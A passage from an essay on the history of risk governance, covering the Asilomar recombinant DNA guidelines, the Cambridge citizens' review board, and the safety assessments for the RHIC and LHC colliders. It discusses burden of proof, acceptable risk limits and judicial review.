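The researchers had their own interests to protect. Cohen worked on plasmids, and he feared that a committee with no plasmid expert would restrict his field unfairly. He threatened to write a rival letter, and Berg then invited him to sign the committee's. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Yi reports that the university defended the application partly as a way to control the technique's safety.

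### From a pause to levels of precaution

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause, and 16 journalists attended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the scientists that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

They disagreed for three days. Watson called for ending the pause without adopting the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, another organiser, asked him what had changed in the six months since he had signed the letter. The British biologist Sydney Brenner asked whether anyone believed the work could be done "with absolutely no hazard". Nobody could honestly say yes, so the question was a shrewd way to persuade people to accept precautions.

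On the last morning an overwhelming majority agreed that the pause was over and that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. When Berg put the organisers' whole statement to a vote, four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen said he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching containment to an experiment's estimated risk as closely as possible, instead of simply allowing or forbidding the experiment. Containment could be physical, using air filters and sealed rooms, or biological, using bacteria and plasmids that could not survive or spread outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues wanted the precautions to be stricter at first and to change as knowledge improved.

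They based many of the risk levels on guesses about where hidden viruses might be. DNA from warm-blooded animals seemed more likely to contain viruses that could infect people, so it needed moderate-risk containment. DNA from frogs, fish and simpler animals usually needed only low-risk containment. They called these levels "interim assignments" and still told scientists to defer some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, those with toxin genes, and those using more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

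An NIH committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting. In the summer of 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines for the research it funded, with separate scales for the room and the bacteria:

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flowed in |
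| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human gut |
| EK2 | K-12 weakened so that only about 1 in 100 million bacteria would survive outside |
| EK3 | EK2 bacteria whose safety researchers had checked by feeding them to animals |

A millilitre of dense culture can contain a billion bacteria, so even at the EK2 survival rate, about ten would survive a spill of that size. But the bacteria would now have to escape the laboratory and survive outside it despite being weakened, which made the second and third steps of the feared sequence much less likely.

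The guidelines kept danger as the default by requiring laboratories to take precautions until someone showed they were unnecessary. But researchers could now do most experiments while the question of danger was still open, if they had a suitable laboratory.

### How do you measure a risk you are not allowed to create?

Fredrickson writes in his memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". To learn whether gut bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA could infect an animal, researchers had to make such bacteria and give them to animals. The rules restricted this kind of experiment most, and few laboratories had the facilities to do it. Leaded gasoline had posed the opposite problem, because almost everybody was already exposed.

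But much useful evidence did not require forbidden experiments. Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, two British specialists in gut bacteria, had tested whether ordinary K-12 survived in the human intestine and passed its plasmids to other bacteria there. They presented evidence at Asilomar that the risk of transfer was low. Fredrickson says the debate moved too quickly for the participants to think it through.

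Experts on intestinal disease discussed the question at a meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, in August 1976 and at a larger one in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the Falmouth meeting, wrote to Fredrickson in July that the participants unanimously agreed that inserting DNA in the laboratory could not make K-12 cause epidemics. The strain did not settle in the human gut, and it had not become a typical intestinal pathogen even when researchers gave it plasmids known to make other strains cause disease.

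This was good evidence about K-12, but it did not cover all the feared routes to harm. Some participants, including the microbiologist Richard Goldstein, told Fredrickson that there had been no such agreement about whether K-12 could pass plasmids to hardier bacteria. A laboratory worker could also be harmed without starting an epidemic. In January 1978, virologists at an American and European workshop concluded that viral genes inside K-12 were probably no more hazardous than the viruses they came from.

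Another reassuring discovery came from basic research in 1977, when biologists found that most animal genes contain extra stretches that the cell has to remove before it can make a protein. Bacteria cannot remove them, so a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to make a working toxin or hormone in *E. coli*. The discovery was less reassuring about genes that researchers had edited or built so that bacteria could use them.

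### The polyoma experiments

The NIH also arranged a direct test. Two of its virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in some rodents. It infects mice very easily, so it was a good way to test whether *E. coli* could deliver a working virus to an animal at all. Their team worked in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, a former centre for biological weapons research in Maryland, and published the main results in March 1979, four years after Asilomar.

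The researchers joined the complete DNA of the virus to a plasmid and put it into weakened K-12. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then checked the animals' blood for antibodies that would reveal an infection. For comparison, they gave mice the virus and its purified DNA. They also tried a second carrier, lambda, a virus that infects bacteria.

| What the mice received | Result |
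|---|---|
| Live bacteria with one copy of the viral DNA, by mouth or injection | No infection found |
| Injected plasmid DNA with one viral copy still joined to it | No infection found |
| The same DNA after an enzyme had cut the viral part free | Infection |
| Injected lambda carrying two viral copies end to end | Infection in some mice, but far less readily than with polyoma virus |

Live bacteria were the most realistic danger, so the first result was the most reassuring. Feeding mice was also a better model of a laboratory accident than injecting them, because injection bypasses the gut. The last result showed that a recombinant could infect an animal if the viral DNA was arranged so that a complete virus could re-form.

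The experiments had a more serious limitation. They looked mainly for infection by a complete virus, but a virus does not need all its genes to make a cell cancerous. *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments* reported that one of two large pieces of polyoma DNA, copied in *E. coli* and purified, efficiently transformed rat cells in a dish without the rest of the virus. A mouse that took up such a fragment would not develop a polyoma infection, so the antibody test would miss it. The viral genes were still potentially dangerous after being copied in bacteria, and safety depended on the bacteria failing to deliver them. Rowe and Martin had good evidence that one weakened strain did fail to deliver them, at least in mice and over a short period.

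### Did the evidence change the rules?

The NIH first substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978. In January 1980 it moved most experiments with K-12 to the lowest level of physical containment. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH's recombinant DNA committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that by about 1982 the committee had essentially completed the task it was given at Asilomar, and that local institutions handled what little oversight remained.

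Many participants say biologists stopped treating recombinant DNA as dangerous because experience showed the dangers to be minimal. Susan Wright, a historian at the University of Michigan who had herself opposed the university's plans for recombinant DNA research in 1976, disputes this. Wright (2016) argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that "the exertion of social interests" settled the issue, rather than the solution of technical problems. She includes the interests of governments, international corporations, genetic engineering firms, scientists and parts of the public.

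Wright's case draws on how people used the findings. At Bethesda in 1976, experts concentrated on epidemics, which they could rule out with more confidence than an infection in a single worker. One participant called this molecular politics rather than molecular biology. In 1977, Congress was considering laws to control the research, and the Falmouth conclusion gave scientists who opposed them a useful argument. None of the bills passed. Wright also used minutes of an October 1978 meeting between federal health officials and drug manufacturers, held two months before the first relaxation of the rules.

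Commercial stakes had also grown. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first genetic engineering companies, in 1976. Researchers at his university broke the NIH rules while racing to clone an insulin gene. Companies had reason to want the safety question settled quickly, even if they didn't want unsafe work.

The timing does not decide between the two accounts, because the evidence and the commercial pressure increased together. A comparison with Britain does not help much either. Britain's advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, and its policy differed from American policy until 1978. The two policies could have become similar after that because both countries had the same new evidence or because neither wanted its industry to fall behind.

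The NIH relaxed its rules furthest for K-12, the strain that experts had studied most, which favours the participants' explanation. Self-interest alone doesn't explain why scientists became less afraid, since they already wanted to publish, win grants and hold patents when they accepted the pause in 1974. They had learned a lot about K-12 since then, which could explain the change.

Wright's account is more convincing on questions that the experiments had not addressed. The polyoma tests could not show what would happen if workers breathed droplets from a factory tank for years. Participants at Asilomar had treated large cultures as riskier than small ones, but by 1980 the NIH committee was reviewing plans for industrial production that companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted voluntarily. The evidence justified easier rules for K-12 in the laboratory, but professional and commercial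 interests help explain why so many people took it to show that the whole technology was safe.

The polyoma results were published a few months after the rules were first relaxed, so their publication cannot have prompted that change. Officials may have known of early findings, but the rules were already changing because of expert judgment about K-12.

### Was the alarm a mistake?

Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee set the research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". He gives no calculation, and he had helped run the system he was judging. The 1974 pause lasted only seven months and covered a minority of experiments. Most of the delay came later, because high-containment laboratories were scarce and the rules stayed strict after many scientists had stopped believing in the danger.

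The precautions burdened some people more than others. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, took gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British centre for biological warfare research, because he feared delays at home. Genentech cloned insulin with an artificial gene, and Yi thinks safety concerns partly determined who won the race to clone it. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half his time as director from 1976 to 1978.

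At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson asked members of one working group how many of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. A few months later he mocked the conference participants as "innocents abroad", saying they had hardly any experience with dangerous microbes and were considering hazards "not even known to exist". He had a point about their inexperience. If Berg had invited more specialists in infectious disease, the scientists might have reached the Falmouth conclusion about K-12 in 1975 instead of 1977.

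Anderson's other complaint is weaker. Restricting only known hazards can never prevent the first accident, and the early makers of CFCs did not know of any hazard either. Walters argues that in 1973 or 1975 scientists had no firm basis for estimating the harm, although they knew that infectious microbes and tumour viruses could endanger laboratory workers. It was worth pausing for a few months to find out more, but keeping strict rules until 1978 is harder to defend.

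Walters blames this less on the strictness of the first guidelines than on their lack of a clear process for revision. Asilomar had set danger as a temporary default, and the guidelines allowed amendments, but nobody had specified when the NIH should review a restriction or what evidence would be enough to lift it. People therefore tended to treat a proposed change as a breach of the rules. By early 1979, even Singer, who had helped to raise the alarm, complained that the NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly.

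Fredrickson thought it unfair to judge Asilomar by the fact that none of the feared accidents had happened since. He was right that later experience cannot show whether the caution was reasonable in 1975. But it is evidence about whether the danger was real, and decades of recombinant DNA work in laboratories and factories have caused no known epidemic of the kind the biologists feared.

### Can scientists set the default alone?

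A group called Science for the People had sent the Asilomar conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. The following year, the question of who should regulate the work reached the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory.

The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had long enjoyed quarrelling with Harvard and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. He asked why anyone would do such experiments in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The councillors talked about the laboratory's sewers, although the NIH rules treated it as a sealed space. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Vellucci and his allies turned a question about research policy into one about local public health, over which the city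 had legal power.

In the summer of 1976 the council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended, and appointed a board of residents to study the risk. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in Science for the People's magazine, lists a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, a businessman and an engineer among its members. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They met every two weeks for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony from scientists, officials, laboratory technicians and critics.

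The board described itself as a citizens' court, and according to Scheffler it wanted proof that the research was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". This reversed the burden of proof in the CFC manufacturers' comparison with a criminal trial, in which the chemicals were presumed innocent.

If the board had applied this standard strictly, it would probably have recommended a ban, since nobody could offer such proof in 1977. Instead, it recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards, such as monitoring the health of researchers. The city adopted rules along these lines in February 1977, banned P4 experiments and set up its own biohazards committee. Its residents had heard much the same arguments as the scientists and reached a similar but stricter compromise.

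The board insisted in its report that decisions about such risks should not be made only "within the inner circles of the scientific establishment", and that the value of knowledge could not justify a risk to people unless informed citizens were willing to accept it. Sheldon Krimsky, a member of the board, also objected that many scientists' assurances rested on analogy and theory rather than measurements. Scientists could contribute more on whether K-12 could survive in a sewer, but this gave them no special authority over how much risk their neighbours should accept.

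The local rules slowed some work. Baltimore, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that the city forbade research that the NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready. But the rules did not keep industry away. When the company Biogen was looking for a site in 1980, it preferred Cambridge partly because the debate there was over, while neighbouring cities might still impose rules of any kind. Biogen helped the city rewrite its ordinance to cover industrial production. Another company, Genetics Institute, faced angry hearings in Somerville and Boston, which had no rules, before it moved to Cambridge in 1982. Vellucci privately warned its chief executive, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company there. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had passed their own rules.

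Scheffler's history usefully corrects the idea that public involvement only delays a technology. But it does not prove that the rules caused the industry's growth, since Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway.

People planning how to handle other risks, including those from AI, have since used Asilomar as a model, as in *The Asilomar Conference*. Its critics object to how the scientists defined the problem and to who attended. The political theorist Benjamin Hurlbut, whose argument *Governing Synthetic Biology* summarises, says that the scientists decided which risks counted and left the public and the law in a passive role. The 1975 meeting discussed accidental escape in detail but largely set aside ecological, ethical and social questions. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* proposes a permanent advisory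 body that would include lay members and debate such questions in public.

In February 2025, researchers from Rice University, Stanford and the Science History Institute held a fiftieth-anniversary meeting called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. Participants compiled reports on different themes instead of voting on a single statement, so the meeting produced no joint ruling on whether scientists alone may set the default. One theme was organisms designed to live outside the laboratory, such as modified crops or microbes that clean up pollution. In *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, an organiser of those discussions points out that the 1975 approach largely equated safety with containment, which cannot work for an organism that people intend to release.

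## Who had to prove what about particle colliders?

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who feared that a new particle collider on Long Island might create a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied in the same issue that this was not credible. He added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of the machine producing strangelets, hypothetical lumps of a new kind of matter, but he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". Within weeks the *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

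The machine was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory. As Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report before the end of July. They finished it on 28 September and concluded that the collider was safe. RHIC started up in 2000.

Robert Kehoe had told the critics of leaded gasoline to prove harm. Brookhaven accepted the burden of proof and tried to show that its collider was safe, but it also chose the assessors and decided whether their answer was good enough. Eric Johnson, a law professor at the University of North Dakota, points out in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that US law leaves federal agencies to judge whether the risks of their own experiments are acceptable.

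### What might a collision create?

RHIC was built to smash gold nuclei into each other at nearly the speed of light. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays almost at once. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter containing many strange quarks might nevertheless be more stable than ordinary matter. If he was right, a disaster could in theory happen like this:

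1. A collision produces a small strangelet with a negative electric charge.
2. The strangelet comes to rest in the surrounding material, attracts a positively charged nucleus and absorbs it.
3. It captures electrons until its charge is negative again, then absorbs another nucleus.
4. It keeps growing until the whole Earth has become a ball of strange matter about 100 metres in radius.

In the Brookhaven committee's revised report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues gave reasons to doubt each condition for this chain. Nobody had found strange matter anywhere, and small lumps of it ought to be unstable. The most stable mixture of quarks should have a positive charge, which would repel other nuclei and make the strangelet harmless. Collisions were also unlikely to produce strangelets, which are cold and dense, because collision debris is extremely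 hot. Using a deliberately generous model, the committee put the chance of RHIC ever making one typical dangerous strangelet at about 2 in 10³⁵.

The committee dismissed black holes more quickly. A black hole forms when enough mass or energy occupies a small enough space that nothing can escape its gravity. The committee estimated that gravity in a RHIC collision would reach at most 1 part in 10²² of the strength required. It called getting anywhere near that strength with any accelerator in the foreseeable future "a pipe dream".

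### Has nature already done the experiment?

These were theoretical arguments about a form of matter nobody had seen, so physicists also looked for evidence from nature. Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei and other particles that cross space at enormous speeds. They have struck the Moon for billions of years, and it has no atmosphere to shield it. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei from space had hit iron nuclei in the lunar soil about 10²⁸ times with at least the energy of Brookhaven's older accelerator. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago. Physicists have used versions of this cosmic-ray argument against nearly every proposed collider disaster.

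The argument from natural collisions works only if they resemble the artificial ones in every way that matters. RHIC's collisions differed from those on the Moon in at least two ways.

The first difference was speed. A strangelet from a cosmic-ray collision on the Moon might fly into the rock so fast that it broke apart, while one made in RHIC's head-on collisions could be almost at rest and survive. Similarly, when a moving car hits a parked one, the wreckage slides down the road, but when two identical cars crash head-on at the same speed, it stays roughly where it is. The second difference was that RHIC used gold, which is rare both in cosmic rays and on the Moon, so the committee had to assume that iron, or a mixture of iron and heavier nuclei, was a good enough substitute.

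Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which was planning similar experiments, tried to fill the gap in the argument about speed. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any strangelets from these collisions would move slowly enough to survive. They would drift into clouds of gas and end up inside new stars, which they would convert into strange matter, releasing at least as much energy as a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so such strangelets must be very rare or impossible.

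This version depends on the strangelets lasting long enough to reach a star. Adrian Kent, a physicist at the University of Cambridge, looked for weaknesses in both arguments. He wrote in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) that if strangelets lived for more than about a millionth of a second but less than a million years, those made in a laboratory could still destroy the Earth while those in space would decay harmlessly. He also noted that a strangelet in space would meet mostly hydrogen, and might react differently with the heavier nuclei found on Earth.

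Kent was playing devil's advocate and did not claim that any of this was likely. Jaffe and colleagues answered such objections fairly by arguing that a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument does not make dangerous strangelets more probable. It only means that the survival of the Moon and stars cannot rule them out.

### How small is small enough?

Both groups converted their evidence into upper limits on the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth during its planned ten years of operation. An upper limit is the highest risk the evidence doesn't rule out, and the true risk may be zero. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) multiplied these limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion. Two of the figures below, 120 and 60,000, come from that paper, and the same multiplication gives the others.

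| Assessment and assumption | Upper limit over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues: rapid destruction | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues: destruction over as long as a billion years | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues: iron hitting iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Jaffe and colleagues: heavy nuclei hitting iron, at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
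| Jaffe and colleagues: iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

If strangelets could form only in collisions between two nuclei about as heavy as gold, like those at RHIC, the Moon gave no useful limit on the risk.

The calculation for the main limit from CERN is short:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

Kent argued that a limit of 1 in 50 million did not by itself make the risk negligible, even though most people would ignore a risk that small to themselves. He reasoned that nobody would have allowed Brookhaven to run an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same average number of deaths is at least as bad.

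The first version of the Brookhaven committee's report was even less careful. It gave limits on the risk of disaster as high as 1 in 10,000, equivalent to 600,000 expected deaths, and described them as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. They had in effect divided ten years by their limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸, so their figure is the running time after which the evidence no longer rules out that a disaster is more likely than not.

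The Moon's survival also didn't justify limits on the risk as low as the committee's. In a note added in 2015, Kent explained that those limits correspond to a risk at which the Moon would have suffered one disaster on average. At that level of risk, it would still have had a 37% chance of escaping by luck. By the rule of three, excluding a risk with 95% confidence requires an average of three disasters, so at that standard the limits should be about three times as high.

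Alvaro De Rújula, who co-wrote the CERN assessment, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. He would have been right if Kent had been estimating deaths, but Kent was asking whether the limit was reassuring by itself, as both groups had suggested. After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven committee removed the comment about a comfortable margin and wrote that it was relying on the theoretical arguments, not trying to decide what limit would be acceptable. Kent thought that position might be defensible, but the laboratory had made a different case in public. He knew of no attempt to have the experiment reauthorised on the revised grounds, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

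Nobody had set an acceptable level of risk beforehand, so there was nothing to compare the limits with. Kent borrowed a standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which capped the risk of killing a group of about five people at one in a million per year. Applied to 6 billion people, the same number of expected deaths gives a maximum acceptable risk of roughly 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. The main CERN limit was about two million times higher. American regulators are similarly cautious with private companies. Johnson notes that they often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

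Kent admitted that his standard leaves out the benefits of the research, and people disagree about how to weigh a tiny chance of extinction. But they could have had that argument before the collider was ready to start. He wanted a group that included experts with no stake in the experiment to agree on acceptable risk limits in advance.

Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, did once name a limit for acceptable risk. Before the first test in 1945, physicists had considered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and burn up the world. Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than three in a million, but that the calculated figure was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

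The wartime physicists had not calculated any such figure. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller had found good physical reasons why the nitrogen in the air would not keep burning, but they conceded a "distant probability" that the process was more complicated than they had assumed and recommended further work. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, told Kent through an intermediary in 2000 that Compton had probably made up the number, and that it was "far, far too large". So unlike Brookhaven, which had risk estimates but no limit, Compton had no estimate to compare with his limit.

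### From "impossible" to "harmless"

CERN was meanwhile building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would reach much higher energies than any earlier machine. The fear of black holes came back in 2001, when two teams of theorists found an exception to the Brookhaven committee's view that making one was a "pipe dream". The committee had assumed that space has three dimensions. If space has extra, hidden dimensions, gravity could be far stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might produce a microscopic black hole every second.

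A CERN-appointed panel accepted this in 2003 but found a new reason for confidence. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and lose mass, and that the smallest ones do so fastest. Any black holes from the LHC would therefore evaporate almost immediately. Nearly all physicists believed Hawking, but nobody had observed the effect. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes emit this radiation. Unruh later said that critics of the LHC had missed his point, and that physics would "really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate.

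CERN then needed an argument that would hold even if Hawking was wrong. Steven Giddings, who had helped to predict the black holes in 2001, worked it out with Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist. Their argument has three layers of protection, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the clearest short account of it.

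They first showed that several physical theories predict the black holes would evaporate rapidly, so the prediction would still hold if just one of those theories were wrong.

Next they supposed that the black holes do last. Many would start with an electric charge, and matter slows down charged objects. Cosmic rays would have made the same black holes in the Earth's atmosphere, and the charged ones would have stopped inside the planet long ago. Since the Earth is still here, a dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge quickly without evaporating. Physicists have good reason to think that a black hole that loses its charge would probably evaporate too.

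Finally, Giddings and Mangano supposed that the black holes are stable and neutral. Black holes made by cosmic rays would then pass straight through the Earth, but some made by the LHC might move slowly enough to stay. They calculated how quickly one could grow. In a universe with seven dimensions, counting time, it would need at least six billion years to consume the Earth, by which time the Sun will probably have swallowed the planet. With five dimensions, the minimum was 300,000 years, which they considered too short to be reassuring.

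For these cases, Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack roughly the mass of the Sun into the volume of the Earth. A white dwarf is dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole. If the LHC could make black holes that would destroy the Earth quickly, cosmic rays would have made them in white dwarfs too, and they would have destroyed the stars long before they reached their known ages. Giddings and Mangano identified eight white dwarfs with suitable masses, ages and magnetic fields, and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

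The white dwarf argument is much better than either of the earlier ones. It doesn't depend on Hawking radiation or the number of dimensions, and it uses old stars whose existence anyone with a good telescope can check. Anyone who thinks the LHC could destroy the Earth has to suppose both that well-supported theories of black holes are wrong and that the physics of white dwarfs is wrong in a way that would explain why these stars have survived.

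### Was the answer fixed in advance?

John Ellis, a CERN theorist who helped write the laboratory's 2008 safety report, told *Physics World* in 2010 that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion". In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson takes this as apparent confirmation that CERN's research had been aimed at a particular result. His footnote gives more of what Ellis said, which sounds less damning. Ellis thought each new worry was interesting to examine, but the answer always came back to cosmic rays, and people had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate this. Scientists can be confident of a review's outcome beforehand because the evidence is already strong.

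But CERN had been just as confident before anyone had found the white-dwarf evidence. The simplest cosmic-ray argument, that the Earth has survived, does not work for neutral black holes, as Giddings and Mangano acknowledged. CERN's safety group then went further than the paper it relied on, writing that the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes had already taken place naturally on Earth, "and the planet still exists".

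CERN had plenty of reasons to want its collider found safe, and all five members of the safety group came from its own theory division. Particle physicists also remembered that the US Congress had cancelled a collider in Texas in 1993 after spending $2 billion on it. In 2007 CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* that officials had been told to describe the probability of disaster as zero, not as very small. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who agreed that RHIC could not make black holes, complained in 2000 that most of the colleagues he had talked to about collider risks seemed more concerned with public relations than with objectivity.

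Physicists improved the scientific argument in the normal way, by finding weaknesses and repairing them. CERN's conclusion and its plan to start the machine stayed the same throughout. When the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga raised new objections shortly before the first collisions were due, Giddings and Mangano answered only some of them, according to Johnson. The physicists may well have been right each time to expect a reassuring answer, but nobody can tell from this record whether they would have stopped if they had found a worrying one.

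### What if the safety argument is wrong?

The claim that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole lasted about two years. The committee had calculated correctly, but within a theory that turned out not to be the only reasonable one. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that any safety calculation can be only so reassuring, because the theory behind it may be wrong.

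An expert who puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion is really giving the chance on the condition that the expert's argument is sound. To get the overall probability, someone has to add the chance of a disaster if the argument is flawed. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. Then:

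P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The overall risk is one in a million, a thousand times higher than the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change this estimate.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The CERN assessment of RHIC needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. High stakes do not prevent mistakes. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would behave. In 2007 an LHC magnet burst during a test, and the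 director of the laboratory that had built the magnet said that four engineering reviews had missed "some very simple balance of forces".

Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be less than 0.15% to meet that limit. They did not think anyone had justified such a low number, so they concluded that CERN's report should not be treated as final.

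Their case is weakest on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which they admit nobody knows how to estimate. Even if Giddings and Mangano were wrong about white dwarfs, a disaster would still require the black holes to exist, fail to evaporate, lose their charge and grow quickly. If each of these had an independent 1 in 100 chance, the chance of disaster would be 1 in 100 million, far below 0.15%. But the chances may not be independent, because someone who is wrong about one part of gravity may be wrong about several.

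In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in treating the Earth's survival as evidence that accelerators are safe. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this by using estimates of when planets formed, and still found that the risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion per year. The years since then without a disaster add little reassurance, partly for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave and partly because a slow-growing black hole could go unnoticed for a very long time.

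In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues advised using several independent arguments, so that a single mistake can't undermine all of them. They praised Giddings and Mangano for doing this. They also recommended that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. Kent had suggested much the same in 2000.

### Could a court have stopped a collider?

Opponents of the LHC asked judges to halt it, which would have changed the default that the project could proceed while the safety question was open. In 2008 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed one such case, *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, for lack of jurisdiction. Johnson found in 2009 that no lawsuit had got far enough for a judge to rule on whether the collider was safe.

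The obstacles to challenging a collider in court were mostly legal. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with immunity from lawsuits in Switzerland and France, where its collider is. In the United States, people can sue a federal agency only where the government has agreed to it. The main law that allows suits over injuries provides for compensation afterwards, which would be useless if an experiment destroyed the world. It also exempts decisions that Congress has left to an agency's discretion. Federal law on administrative procedure could support a challenge to a risky experiment, but Johnson thinks it is too vague to make reluctant judges take one on.

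Johnson argues that courts should hear these cases and not simply defer to the agency. A judge can't check a calculation about five-dimensional gravity, and nearly all the experts who can are involved in the experiment or know people who are. He therefore suggests that judges examine how the safety argument came about. They would ask whether its theoretical foundations might be defective or the scientific work faulty, whether the scientists had been credulous or neglectful, and whether bias or outside influence had affected them.

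Johnson later added that a judge should trust a simple argument more than a complicated one, because a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for wishful judgment. A judge could also compare what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say about other people's risks. His example is the particle physicist Lisa Randall, who thought the danger from the LHC was essentially nonexistent. But when she wrote about the financial crisis, she warned that experts can be short-sighted and have conflicts of interest, and that they had ignored unlikely events. She acknowledged the tension between these views and did not claim to have resolved it.

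These questions would have exposed real problems at Brookhaven and CERN, such as the confident language in the first RHIC report, but they are less good at showing whether a conclusion is true. The argument from white dwarfs is the strongest of the three that CERN relied on, yet it would do badly on several of Johnson's tests because it is long and complicated and one of its authors worked for CERN. A judge worried by the answers could order the laboratory to pay for a second team, with no connection to the experiment, to look for flaws before the machine started. This would give the court some evidence about the physics itself.

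## Did the default decide the outcomes, and what decided the default?

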